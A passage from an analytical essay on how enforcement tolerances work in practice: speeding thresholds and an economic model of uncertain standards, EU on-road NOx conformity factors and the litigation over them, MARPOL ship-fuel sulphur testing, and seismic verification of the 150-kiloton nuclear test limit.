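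This matters a good deal to a government deciding whether to pay for a campaign or change a threshold, but less for understanding how a known tolerance affects drivers. A threshold can influence drivers only through what they believe about it, so an announced cut is a reasonable test of that effect.

The threshold fell by 16 km/h and the mean speed by 2.5 km/h, about a sixth as much. Some of the drop in mean speed probably came from drivers who were already within the limit. Former speeders made up about a quarter of the traffic, so to account for the whole drop they would have had to slow by about 10 km/h on average, yet half as many vehicles as before were still over the limit. The other drivers may have been stuck behind slower cars or influenced by the publicity, or they may have wanted more of a margin once the threshold was only 4 km/h away.

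Finland later lowered its thresholds nationwide. Police had typically tolerated 15 to 20 km/h over the limit, but from autumn 2009 they gave written notices at 6 to 10 km/h over and fines at 11 km/h or more over. Kallberg reported early signs that drivers knew about the new thresholds and that some took them into account.

### Does a known tolerance become the limit?

The British "pseudo speed limit" is an example of a general argument against announced tolerances, which has three premises:

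1. Drivers know, or can work out, the reading at which penalties begin.
2. They choose their speed according to the risk of a penalty, and not according to the number on the sign.
3. A reading below the threshold has no consequences.

If all three are true, drivers who want to go faster will drive just below the threshold, which becomes the real limit. The tolerance then no longer protects them from measurement error. Someone who aims for 34 mph in a British 30 zone will get a penalty if the device reads 1 mph too high, just as someone at 30 would if penalties began at 31. These drivers could ask for a further tolerance on the same grounds as the first. When fines in Estonia began at 3 km/h over the limit, violations of 3 to 5 km/h looked like carelessness. Now that fines begin at 6 km/h, violations of 6 to 8 km/h may look the same.

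There is good evidence that drivers can learn the threshold. Britain publishes it, Estonian newspapers report it, and some New Zealand motorists thought they had detected one in the camera settings. There is much less support for the premise that drivers respond only to penalties. On the Finnish road, about three quarters of vehicles kept to the posted limit when the camera tolerance was 20 km/h. Some of those drivers may not have known about the tolerance, and some may have been in slow traffic, but the figure is hard to reconcile with everyone driving at the threshold. A more modest version of the argument still holds, that a generous tolerance leads some drivers to go faster and a smaller one slows them down.

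Police could keep the threshold secret so that drivers cannot aim for it. Secrecy is difficult to maintain when a force sends out hundreds of thousands of notices, because drivers can compare the lowest speeds that were fined. It also sacrifices the consistency and transparency that British police chiefs seek by publishing their figures. People subject to a rule often value clarity for its own sake. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large corporations will accept less favorable rules as long as the rules are clear. Uncertainty also does not reliably make people more careful, as the economic model below shows.

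A second reply is to publish the threshold but keep the power to penalize people below it. British police have this power, and Hatton says they should use it case by case. A summons for a relatively low speed might be appropriate, for instance, near a school at certain times of day or in bad weather. Drivers then cannot be sure that 34 mph is safe from prosecution. But a power that the police rarely use will affect few drivers, and a camera that records only from the threshold upward provides no cases below it for them to consider. If officers used the power often, they would bring back the inconsistency that the thresholds were meant to reduce.

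The authorities could also set a lower limit to account for people using the tolerance. Under the British formula, a limit of 25 mph would mean penalties from about 30 mph. This would work well if everyone drove at the threshold, but many people obey the sign, and they would drive more slowly than anyone intended. The difference in speed between them and the drivers who use the whole tolerance would remain, along with the danger that worries Sirk. Lowering the limit would also build an allowance for error into it, which ISO's standard on checking conformity advises against.

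### When uncertainty makes people too careful or not careful enough

Richard Craswell and John Calfee developed an influential economic model of how people behave when they do not know exactly where the law will draw the line. They set it out in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), and followed it with a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee 1986). They mainly had vague standards in mind, such as "reasonable care", but noted that random error in measuring a person's behavior affects incentives in the same way. The model therefore fits both a secret speeding threshold and an inaccurate camera.

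Suppose a driver chooses a speed *x*. Going faster brings a benefit *B(x)* to the driver and imposes an expected cost *L(x)* on other people. Let *F(x)* be the chance of a penalty at that speed. If the penalty equals the whole cost to others, the driver's expected payoff is

*B(x)* − *F(x)* × *L(x)*.

The best speed for society, *x\**, is the one at which a little more speed would benefit the driver exactly as much as it would cost everyone else. At that speed, the driver's gain from going slightly faster is

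[1 − *F(x\*)*] × *L′(x\*)* − *F′(x\*)* × *L(x\*)*,

where *L′* and *F′* are the rates at which the cost and the chance of a penalty rise with speed. The part before the minus sign is an incentive to speed. The driver may escape the penalty, and so will not bear the full cost of going faster. The part after it is an incentive to slow down, because each extra km/h makes it more likely that the driver will have to pay the entire bill. If the incentive to speed is larger, the driver goes too fast, and if the incentive to slow down is larger, the driver goes too slowly.

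These incentives may not cancel out, even if errors for and against the driver are equally likely. Calfee and Craswell give an example in which errors are symmetrical around the best level of care and people are still likely to be too careful. Risk aversion strengthens this tendency.

The incentive to leave a safety margin also depends on the type of penalty. If drivers pay only for the harm they cause by exceeding the limit, a small excess costs them almost nothing and the incentive disappears. In the model, drivers then always take too little care. With a fixed fine, driving 1 km/h over the limit costs as much as driving 10 over, so a driver close to the limit has a strong reason to stay well below it.

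With a fixed fine, the same driver can end up above or below the limit, depending on the camera's accuracy. In this example, the limit is 50 km/h, which is also the best speed for society. A camera measures every car, and the fine is $100 for any reading above 50. A driver in a hurry values each extra km/h at $10 but never wants to exceed 55. The table gives the driver's expected payoff, counting the benefit from 48 km/h upward, for a perfect camera and for cameras with standard uncertainties of 1 and 5 km/h.

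| Speed (km/h) | Benefit of speed | Payoff, perfect camera | Payoff, *u* = 1 km/h | Payoff, *u* = 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 | −$37 |
| 48 | $0 | $0 | **−$2** | −$34 |
| 49 | $10 | $10 | −$6 | −$32 |
| 50 | $20 | **$20** | −$30 | −$30 |
| 51 | $30 | −$70 | −$54 | −$28 |
| 52 | $40 | −$60 | −$58 | −$26 |
| 55 | $70 | −$30 | −$30 | **−$14** |

With a perfect camera, the driver goes at exactly 50 km/h. If the camera has a small error, the risk of a fine is 50% at 50 km/h but only 2% at 48, so the driver does better by slowing down by 2 km/h. If the error is large, slowing to 48 lowers the risk only to 34%, which saves about $16 in expected fines but costs $20 in lost time. The driver then does better by going at 55 and accepting an 84% chance of a fine.

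The driver's uncertainty about a secret threshold would have the same effect. Uncertainty within a narrow range would make drivers more cautious, but too wide a range could eliminate that extra caution. Raising the fine is not an easy remedy either, because with the poor camera, a $300 fine would make this driver slow from 55 km/h to 43.

The model assumes that people calculate and that they control their speed precisely. It explains little about drivers who drift over the limit without noticing, who according to the Estonian police account for many of the smallest violations. But it helps explain why allowances for device error and for leniency can have different effects on drivers who do calculate. Suppose the camera has an uncertainty of 1 km/h and the police announce they will fine only readings above 52. The driver now does best at 50 instead of 48, so the tolerance has removed the excess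 caution without encouraging speeding. If the police add another 3 km/h of leniency and fine only readings above 55, the driver does best at 53 and uses all of the extra allowance to speed.

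## Pollution limits with a tolerance written into the rule

Two sets of pollution rules write the tolerance into the law, whereas police forces set their speeding thresholds as policy and can change them without asking a legislature. The EU lets a car's measured emissions in a road test exceed the legal limit, and a shipping treaty lets the fuel on board a ship test slightly above its sulphur limit. The EU's tolerance led to a court case over who had the authority to set it. The shipping treaty gives a tolerance to the ship but not to the company that sold it the fuel.

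### Measuring a car's exhaust on the road

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases that irritate the airways and help to form smog. The EU's Euro 6 standard, which has applied to new types of car since September 2014, limits a diesel car to 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer (mg/km) and a gasoline car to 60. Authorities used to check compliance only in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed driving cycle. On real roads, the first Euro 6 diesels typically emitted three to seven times the limit, according to *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018). One reason was that the laboratory cycle did not resemble normal driving, and another was that some cars had "defeat devices", which weakened the pollution controls outside test conditions.

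The EU therefore added a road test. Testers attach a portable emissions measurement system to the car and drive it in ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes. Every second, the system measures the concentration of NOx in the exhaust, *c*, and the rate at which exhaust flows out, *q*. It also records the distance driven, *d*. The emissions per kilometer are

*k* × (*c*₁*q*₁ + *c*₂*q*₂ + …) / *d*,

where *k* is a constant for the fuel. Errors in any of the three measurements affect the result. The most troublesome is drift, a shift in the gas analyzer's zero point that makes it show NOx when there is none. Laboratories largely avoid drift because they collect the exhaust in bags and analyze it once, right after calibrating the analyzer. A portable analyzer has to keep measuring for the whole trip.

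A car passes the road test if its emissions don't exceed the legal limit multiplied by a "conformity factor". *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) introduced the factor in two steps. The first was 2.1, which allowed diesel cars 168 mg/km against a limit of 80 mg/km. Its stated purpose was to let manufacturers "gradually adapt". The second was 1.5, or 120 mg/km, which the European Commission described as full compliance with the limit plus a margin for the extra uncertainty of portable equipment. On that account, the first step gave diesel cars 40 mg/km of measurement tolerance and another 48 mg/km of leniency.

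### How much of the margin was error

The 50% margin was larger than the Commission's own scientists had first estimated. In October 2015 its Joint Research Centre put the extra uncertainty of portable equipment at up to 30%, with 10 points for the general accuracy of the instruments and 20 for drift. That estimate covered engines of up to 3 liters and assumed that drift builds up steadily during the trip. Larger engines produce more exhaust, so the same drift in concentration adds more milligrams per kilometer, and drift that begins at the start of a trip causes more error than drift that grows slowly. Giechaskiel and colleagues, who all worked for the Commission, therefore regard 50% as a conservative figure that covers a wide range of engines.

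They also describe how the Joint Research Centre reviewed the margin in 2017. The scientists first considered errors proportional to the reading, allowing 10% for the flow meter's accuracy, 4% for distance and 1% or 2% each for several smaller errors. Because these errors are independent and unlikely all to point the same way, the scientists took the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 12%. They then added 3% for imperfect timing between the instruments and subtracted 3% for the laboratory's own uncertainty, since the margin was meant to cover only the extra error of road equipment. This left the total at about 12%, which is a little under 10 mg/km at the limit of 80 mg/km.

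The rules also allowed the zero point to drift by 5 parts per million (ppm) during a test. Drift that grew steadily would add at most 10 mg/km to the result, but drift that appeared at once and stayed could add 25 mg/km for a large engine or in city driving. With drift included, the total error was 24% of the limit on the first assumption and 43% on the second.

The Commission adopted the larger figure, although drift was usually far below the permitted 5 ppm. In 384 checks, it averaged less than 0.5 ppm and exceeded 5 ppm only about 2% of the time. Most of the 43% margin thus covered an error that was allowed but rare. The scientists considered only upward drift because they wanted to ensure that instrument error alone would not fail a car. This is guarded rejection based on a worst-case error instead of a probability, much like the 2 mph device tolerance on British speed cameras.

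Because the margin depended on the largest permitted drift, regulators could shrink it by requiring instruments that drift less. The original rules in effect allowed 10 ppm of drift for NOx, 5 ppm for each of the two gases that make it up. Instrument manufacturers supported halving that total, and the Commission did so in 2017.

Expressing the tolerance as a percentage caused another problem. Drift adds roughly the same number of milligrams whether a car is clean or dirty, so it is a larger percentage of a lower limit. Giechaskiel and colleagues calculate an extra uncertainty of 14% to 17% at 500 mg/km but 29% to 54% at 60 mg/km, the limit for gasoline cars. A factor of 1.43 gave a gasoline car 26 mg/km of tolerance, less than the worst-case error of 32 mg/km. In the United States, where regulators add a fixed amount to the limit, the allowance also grew as a percentage of the limit. For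 engines built from 2007 to 2009, it was about 23% of the 2007 standard. Regulators cut it by two thirds for engines after 2010, but it was then more than 60% of the new standard, because the standard had fallen faster than the error.

### From 2.1 to 1.10

The factor fell in several stages, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on the road test. The Commission replaced 1.5 with 1.43 in November 2018, before 1.5 had ever applied. The Joint Research Centre then suggested a margin of 32% in 2020 and 23% in 2021. The amounts in the table are for a diesel car with a limit of 80 mg/km.

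| Conformity factor | Dates | Highest road reading (mg/km) | Allowance for instrument error (mg/km) | Leniency (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | New types from September 2017 | 168 | 40 | 48 |
| 1.5 | Planned for January 2020 but never applied | 120 | 40 | 0 |
| 1.43 | New types from January 2020 | 114 | 34 | 0 |
| 1.10 | Regulation of February 2023 (Euro 6e) | 88 | 8 | 0 |

The last reduction set the margin well below the 23% the scientists had suggested. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) cites their two reviews as the reason for a lower margin, but it also changed how testers calculate the result. Some of the drop from 43% to 10% may therefore come from the new calculation rather than better instruments.

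The 2023 regulation also changed the legal form of the tolerance. Testers now adjust for the error margin when they calculate a car's final result, which must not exceed the limit itself. With a 10% margin, a reading of 88 mg/km becomes a final result of 80. A car passes or fails exactly as it would if the limit were 88, but the 10% is now legally a correction to the measurement, and the limit stays at 80.

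Euro 7, the next standard, keeps this approach. It has applied to new types of car since November 29, 2026, and will apply to all new cars a year later, with more time for small manufacturers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) requires testers to calculate the final road result according to UN Regulation 168, an international version of the EU's road test, and the result must stay within the Euro 7 limits. DieselNet reports that the UN regulation has the same margins as Euro 6e, including 10% for NOx. The EU's amendments to the UN test concern data reporting and the particle counter, according to MarkLines' *The details of Ricardo EMLEG*, so the 10% margin appears to apply under Euro 7 too.

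### The challenge by Paris, Brussels and Madrid

The EU's two legislative bodies, the European Parliament and the Council, set the limit of 80 mg/km in a 2007 regulation. The Commission introduced the conformity factors on its own, using a power to lay down test procedures. Paris, Brussels and Madrid asked the EU's General Court to annul the factors, arguing that they stopped the cities from restricting cars that passed the road test but emitted more than Euro 6 allowed. This was urgent for Paris and Madrid because the Commission was pursuing France and Spain for persistently breaking air quality limits, as ClientEarth's *Cities as the new environmental watchdog in the EU* explains.

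The cities won in the General Court of the European Union in December 2018. According to the court's press release, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), the NOx limits were an essential element of the 2007 regulation, so only the legislature could change them. The regulation also required cars to meet the limits in real driving. When the Commission multiplied the limits for the road test, it in effect amended them, which it had no power to do. The court annulled the factors but left the rest of the road test in place. It kept the factors in force for a transitional period to give the EU time to change the law.

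The court added that technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but that a gap this large made it impossible to know whether a car met Euro 6. This is not quite right for the first factor, because testers could be confident that a car that showed 160 mg/km broke the limit. It was over by twice the error that the Commission had allowed for, and it still passed. The argument fits the second factor better, since a car that showed 115 mg/km, with a possible error of 40, might have been emitting anything from 75 to 155. But any measurement tolerance lets through some inconclusive readings, even if a smaller one lets through fewer. It follows from the court's argument that a tolerance can be too wide to count as one, but the court did not have to decide how wide, because it had already found that the Commission lacked the power.

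In June 2019 the European Commission asked the legislature to enact the same factors. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* stressed that the court had not questioned the technical need for them. Parliament and the Council could not agree on the proposal and were still deadlocked in April 2021. Parliament wanted the factors to end by September 30, 2022, after which a car's raw road reading would have to meet the limit. The Council replied that portable equipment was still inaccurate and that the factors should not be phased out without scientific evidence and significant technical progress.

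The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ended the case on January 13, 2022, by ruling the cities' actions inadmissible. Its adviser, the advocate general, had sided with the cities in 2021, as Courthouse News reported. A city can challenge an EU regulation of this kind only if the regulation is of "direct concern" to it, meaning that the regulation directly affects the city's legal position and leaves no discretion to those who carry it out. The cities had relied on a directive that forbade EU countries to restrict the "circulation on the road" of approved vehicles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), that ban concerned access to the market and did not stop a city from limiting traffic to protect the environment. The conformity factors therefore did not directly affect the cities' powers.

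The cities lost because they had always had the freedom they were trying to defend. The judgment set aside the 2018 ruling without deciding whether the Commission had been entitled to set the factors, so the annulment never took effect. The General Court's reasoning about the Commission's power to set them is no longer binding, but no higher court has rejected it.

### Who may set a tolerance

An allowance's purpose largely determines whether it needs the legislature's approval. A measurement tolerance is part of the test method, so technical staff should set it. Leniency, such as extra time for an industry to adapt, changes the policy. If an agency can call leniency an error allowance, it can weaken a limit without the legislature's consent. A compute treaty would have the same problem if a technical body could set the tolerance on its own.

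One way to tell an error allowance from a grace period for manufacturers is to check whether the number can be reconstructed from the errors it is supposed to cover. The 1.43 factor passes this test, since its parts add up to 43%, although the assumption about drift was generous. The 2.1 factor fails because it had more to do with the state of the car industry. The Commission's scientists had gathered results from 234 trips in 36 Euro 6 diesels and found that median emissions were about four times the limit. An error allowance should also shrink when the instruments improve, as the margin did after 2017, while a grace period should have an end date, as the 2.1 factor did.

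Car manufacturers can treat even an allowance that accurately reflects measurement error as a weaker limit, as drivers do when they aim just below the speed at which fines begin. A manufacturer can test its own model many times and learn its true emissions much more precisely than a regulator can from one trip. If the instruments are right on average, a car designed to show about 100 mg/km really emits about that much. It will usually pass under the 1.43 factor, so the allowance protects a manufacturer that exceeds the limit on purpose.

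The EU has a partial remedy for this. Since the 2018 revision, manufacturers have had to declare the highest NOx emissions that a model will show on the road. If the declared figure is below the legal limit, cars in use are later checked against that figure plus the error margin. With a 10% margin, a manufacturer that declares 50 mg/km must take corrective action if its cars test above 55 mg/km, even though the general rule would allow 88. This works only for manufacturers that choose to declare a low figure.

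Under the Commission's 2019 proposal, the legislature would have set the conformity factors, and the Commission could have revised the final ones each year, but only downward. This was a sensible compromise because technical staff could have lowered the margin as instruments improved, without being able to weaken the limit. Its drawback was that they could not have raised the margin if the instruments had turned out to be worse than expected. The Commission lowered the margin in 2023 by its own regulation, as it had done in 2018.

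For Euro 7, the legislature again set the limits and left the test methods to the Commission. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) list what the Commission may decide, including how to use portable equipment and how well test equipment must perform. A 10% error margin falls easily within those powers, but a 110% margin would probably bring the old dispute back to court.

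### Sulphur in ship fuel

Ships burn heavy fuels that contain sulphur, which pollutes the air as sulphur oxides. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has limited the sulphur content of their fuel to 0.50% by mass since January 1, 2020, and sets a stricter limit of 0.10% in certain sea areas. The rules are in the treaty's Annex VI, and an appendix to that annex sets out how authorities should test fuel and judge the result.

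*Resolution MEPC.324(75)* (2020) rewrote the appendix. The environment committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency through which governments regulate shipping, adopted the new text in November 2020. The text would count as accepted unless a third of the treaty's parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, objected by October 1, 2021. It came into force on April 1, 2022. The tolerance therefore went through the treaty's own amendment procedure, which gave the countries bound by the limit a chance to block it. The legislature that set the EU's NOx limit gave no such approval to the conformity factors.

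The appendix has separate procedures for fuel that a supplier delivers and fuel on a ship. At delivery, the parties keep a sealed sample, called the delivered sample. Inspectors can later take an in-use sample from the fuel the ship is burning or an onboard sample from fuel it carries for later use.

The laboratory work is the same for all three. The laboratory checks that the seal is intact, mixes the sample thoroughly and tests two portions one after the other. If the results differ by more than the test method's "repeatability", the variation expected when one laboratory tests the same fuel twice, it discards both and tests two new portions. If those also differ by too much, it must find and fix the cause before continuing. When the two results are close enough, it reports their average to two decimal places.

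Authorities judge the average differently depending on the type of sample. A delivered sample meets the requirement at 0.50% and fails at 0.51%. An in-use or onboard sample passes up to the limit plus 0.59*R*, which the appendix gives as 0.53%. Under the stricter limit of 0.10%, such a sample passes up to 0.11%.

*R* is the test method's reproducibility, conventionally defined as the difference that two competent laboratories' results for the same fuel will exceed only 5% of the time. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation of √2 × *u*, where *u* is the standard uncertainty of one result, so *R* is 1.96 × √2 × *u*, or about 2.77*u*. Multiplying *R* by 0.59 gives 1.64*u*, the usual guard band for 95% confidence with a single limit. The rule therefore applies guarded rejection at 95% confidence to the ship and simple acceptance to the delivered sample.

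A tolerance of 0.03 percentage points implies that *u* is about 0.018 points. The table uses this figure to show how often each sample would fail if results were not rounded.

| True sulphur content | Chance that a delivered sample fails | Chance that a sample from the ship fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.53% | 95% | 50% |

A supplier that blends fuel to exactly 0.50% obeys the law but has an even chance of failing a test. The International Bunker Industry Association (IBIA) represents the trade in ship fuel (bunkers), and its *Changes to sulphur verification procedures under MARPOL Annex VI* therefore advises suppliers to aim for 0.47%, the limit minus 0.59*R*, so that they can be 95% sure of passing. The law does not require this guard band, but the lack of a tolerance gives suppliers a good reason to adopt it.

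### Why the supplier carries the error

The main reason for this division is that the producer and the supplier decide what goes into the fuel, as the ship insurer Gard points out in *Are you 95% confident that your very low sulphur fuel* (2020), while the ship can only buy it and test it. A supplier can reduce its risk by blending in a little more low-sulphur fuel, but Gard expected suppliers to blend close to the limit to save on expensive ingredients. A hard limit on the delivered sample makes the supplier bear the risk of doing so, since it also makes the saving.

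The rule also fits existing practice in the fuel trade. Under ISO 4259, the standard for interpreting tests of petroleum products, a supplier's own result must not exceed the specification limit. A buyer with a single test result must accept the fuel as meeting the specification unless the result exceeds the limit plus 0.59*R*. The new appendix gives ships the same tolerance as buyers. If a test of the ship's fuel shows 0.52%, the owner has no claim against the supplier, but inspectors who get the same result from an onboard sample will not penalize the ship. Above 0.53%, the ship is in breach, and the owner may be able to recover losses from the supplier. Without this tolerance, owners could have been penalized for fuel they had no right to reject.

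Staggering the two decision points also makes honest measurements less likely to contradict each other. If a supplier aims for 0.47% as advised, the chance that laboratory error will make the fuel fail a test on board is less than one in a thousand. If everyone used a single decision point of 0.50% and suppliers blended right up to it, about half of all tests on ships would fail.

Drivers and car manufacturers can use up their tolerance on purpose. The sulphur rule mostly avoids this because it gives a tolerance to the ship but not to the company that chooses the sulphur content. The same principle could guide how to divide risk among the companies involved in an AI training run.

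The tolerance allows for differences between laboratories but not for what happens to the fuel on board. The European Commission's *IMO* (2018), a draft EU submission to the agency, notes that the sulphur content of a sample can depend on where in the ship's pipes and tanks inspectors draw it. Old fuel left in a tank could have a similar effect. The limit before 2020 was 3.50%, and if fuel at that level made up 1% of a tank otherwise filled with 0.50% fuel, it would raise the sulphur content to 0.53% and use up the whole tolerance.

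Whether a ship gets the tolerance also depends on which sample inspectors test. Authorities may test the delivered sample, which has no tolerance, and Gard warned in January 2020 that fuel acceptable under the sales contract could then fail at 0.51%. Such a result is primarily evidence against the supplier. A shipowner with an earlier test below 0.53% could argue that it had acted in good faith, but Gard said there was no guarantee that authorities would agree.

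### The second laboratory

Until the amendment, the appendix covered only the delivered sample and handled borderline results by retesting. The fuel passed if the first laboratory's average was 0.50% or less and failed if it was above 0.53%. For an average in between, the authority was supposed to send the sample to a second laboratory, which tested two more portions. The fuel then passed if the average of all four results was no higher than the limit. If the four results differed by more than *R*, the authority could discard them all and start again.

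The Commission's 2018 submission gave several reasons for dropping the second laboratory. A second test was costly and complicated, and some ports and countries had no suitably accredited laboratory. Authorities therefore treated the second stage as optional, so the same result could lead to different outcomes in different places. The EU's members alone carried out more than 28,000 sulphur inspections from 2015 to 2017, over a fifth of them with samples, and expected to do more once the new limit applied. The Commission also wrote that there was statistical proof that repeat testing would not make the outcome more certain.

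The practical reasons are stronger than the statistical one. Suppose a delivered fuel truly contains 0.49% sulphur, *u* is 0.018 points and the two laboratories' errors are independent. The fuel has about a 29% chance of failing with one laboratory and about a 15% chance under the old procedure. Fuel at 0.53% would fail about 95% of the time under either. The second laboratory roughly halved the risk of failing for a supplier just within the limit, but hardly helped one that was clearly over it. Its main weakness was that suppliers could not be sure of getting a second test.

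To keep some protection for suppliers, IBIA and IPIECA, an oil and gas industry association, asked the IMO committee at its 2019 meeting to give the delivered sample the same tolerance as the others, or at least to keep the second laboratory. IBIA reports significant support for the idea, but a small majority firmly opposed it. The two associations did get the wording changed. The draft had made the laboratory's results final, whereas under the adopted text the authority must evaluate them. An authority that doubts a result of 0.51% can therefore still ask a second laboratory, but it does not have to, so the outcome for suppliers may again depend on the port.

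## The 150-kiloton nuclear test limit and other arms-control limits

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limits underground nuclear weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the explosive power of 150,000 tons of TNT and roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. An underground explosion can't be repeated to check a doubtful reading, the way a port authority can retest fuel for sulphur. In the 1970s and 1980s, each side had to judge the size of the other's explosions from instruments thousands of kilometers away, and the two countries argued for years over the results.

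Instrument accuracy had little to do with the choice of 150 kilotons. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the delegations drafted the treaty with a blank where the limit would go. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the secretary of defense insisted on at least that much. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty on July 3, 1974.

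Both countries began observing the limit in 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. In the meantime the United States set off about 220 nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

### An allowance with no stated size

Weapon designers could not predict a device's yield exactly, so a test planned for 150 kilotons might yield 160. In October 1974 the two governments agreed orally that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The full wording went into the public record when President Ford sent the treaty to the Senate in 1976, and FAS's *TTBT* reproduces it.

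This allowance excuses a test whose true yield was over the limit, so it is a form of leniency and is unrelated to measurement error. It is restricted by the number of breaches and the tester's intent, but it sets no upper bound on the size of a breach.

The missing bound worried Fred Iklé, the director of the US arms control agency, who learned of the agreement more than a year after it was made. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Iklé (1976) called the agreement "too loose" and asked for considerably tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them. The White House kept the loose version. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, the national security adviser, Scowcroft, wrote that the US negotiator should confirm the understanding without committing the United States to any permissible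 size of breach. The administration would tell the Senate that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

Scowcroft's memorandum does not explain why the size of a "slight" breach had to be left undefined. One advantage is that neither side had a higher number to aim for, whereas British drivers can aim for 34 mph in a 30 mph zone. The disadvantage is that the two governments could disagree about what "slight" meant. They also could not tell from a seismograph whether a breach was intended.

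Scowcroft also confirmed that the United States would design tests for yields up to 150 kilotons. If actual yields are as likely to be above the predicted yield as below it, about half of the tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed the limit. A country with ten such tests a year could then expect five breaches, well beyond the allowance. Suppose, for illustration, that actual yields vary around the design yield with a standard deviation of 10%. To expect only one breach in ten tests, the country would have to design for about 133 kilotons. The cap on the number of breaches therefore gives a country that tests often a reason to design below the limit, even without a cap on the size of each breach.

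The understanding applied to actual yields, but neither government knew the actual yields of the other's tests. It also did not provide for a dispute in which one side measured a test at 200 kilotons and the other denied that yield.

### From seismic waves to kilotons

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, much as an earthquake does. The fastest are P waves, which travel like sound by compressing the rock. Seismologists measure the height of these waves at many stations, correct for distance and take a logarithm to get the magnitude. They then convert magnitude to yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

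magnitude = *a* + *b* × log(yield) + bias correction.

The United States had fitted its formula mainly to its own tests in Nevada, where the rock deep underground is unusually hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits waves well. The same explosion produces larger P waves there than in Nevada, so the Nevada formula overestimates Soviet yields. The bias correction is meant to remove this systematic error.

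American scientists had seen how large the error could be in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula estimated the yield at 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual value.

There is also random error, because local rock can focus or scatter the waves on their way to each station. Seismologists state the combined uncertainty as a factor. A factor of two means that the true yield has a 95% chance of being between half and twice the estimate. Errors multiply or divide the yield because they follow a bell curve in magnitude, which is logarithmic. The logarithmic scale also avoids the absurd results that the radar formula gives when the uncertainty is large, because repeatedly halving a yield never makes it negative.

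For a limit *L* and an uncertainty factor *F* at 95%, the decision points for 95% confidence are:

- guarded rejection: find a breach at readings of *L* × *F*^0.84 or more;
- guarded acceptance: clear readings of *L* / *F*^0.84 or less.

The exponent is 1.64 divided by 1.96 because the factor describes a two-sided range and a limit has only one side. With a factor of two and a limit of 150 kilotons, a reading must be at least 268 kilotons to show a breach and at most 84 kilotons to show compliance.

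### The "likely violation"

In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring center began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction. But van der Vink and Paine write that the panel recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

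The panel had in effect built a guard band into its estimate. It is legitimate to choose a cautious decision point to avoid false acceptance, but here that caution changed the estimate itself, and officials then compared the result with the limit as if it were the best available estimate.

The US government kept its constants secret, but an example shows how much half a correction could matter. Suppose a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to the magnitude, and the right correction is 0.35, the value behind some published estimates. Without correction, a test of exactly 150 kilotons would be estimated at about 440 kilotons. With half the correction, the estimate would still be about 260 kilotons.

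In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements. The findings in the excerpt published by the Reagan Library (1984) vary in certainty. The administration had determined that the Soviet Union was violating some agreements, had "almost certainly" violated another and had "probably" violated parts of a third. It found that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the 150-kiloton test limit. The administration repeated this finding in February 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985) and again in 1987.

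Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that the agencies split three to three on whether a violation was probable. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the secretary of defense believed it was, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. The split arose from disagreement over the size of the bias correction, and Reagan broke the tie.

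Critics outside the administration thought the charge came from geological errors, and Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) attributed it to a failure to account properly for differences between the test sites. The fullest review is *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress. It found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same method put a similar number of American tests above the limit. All the Soviet estimates were within the range expected, at 90% confidence, if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons.

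The comparison with American tests is the most persuasive part of the argument. It shows that a country testing up to the limit would produce a handful of high readings, though it does not prove that either country complied, since both might have exceeded the limit. The office compared the situation to a 55 mph speed limit, under which the police ignore a radar reading of 58.7. By that standard, it thought, concluding that a violation had probably occurred would require a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons. Such a reading gives more than 90% confidence that the test exceeded the limit if the uncertainty factor is 1.3, but only 70% to 75% if it is 2.

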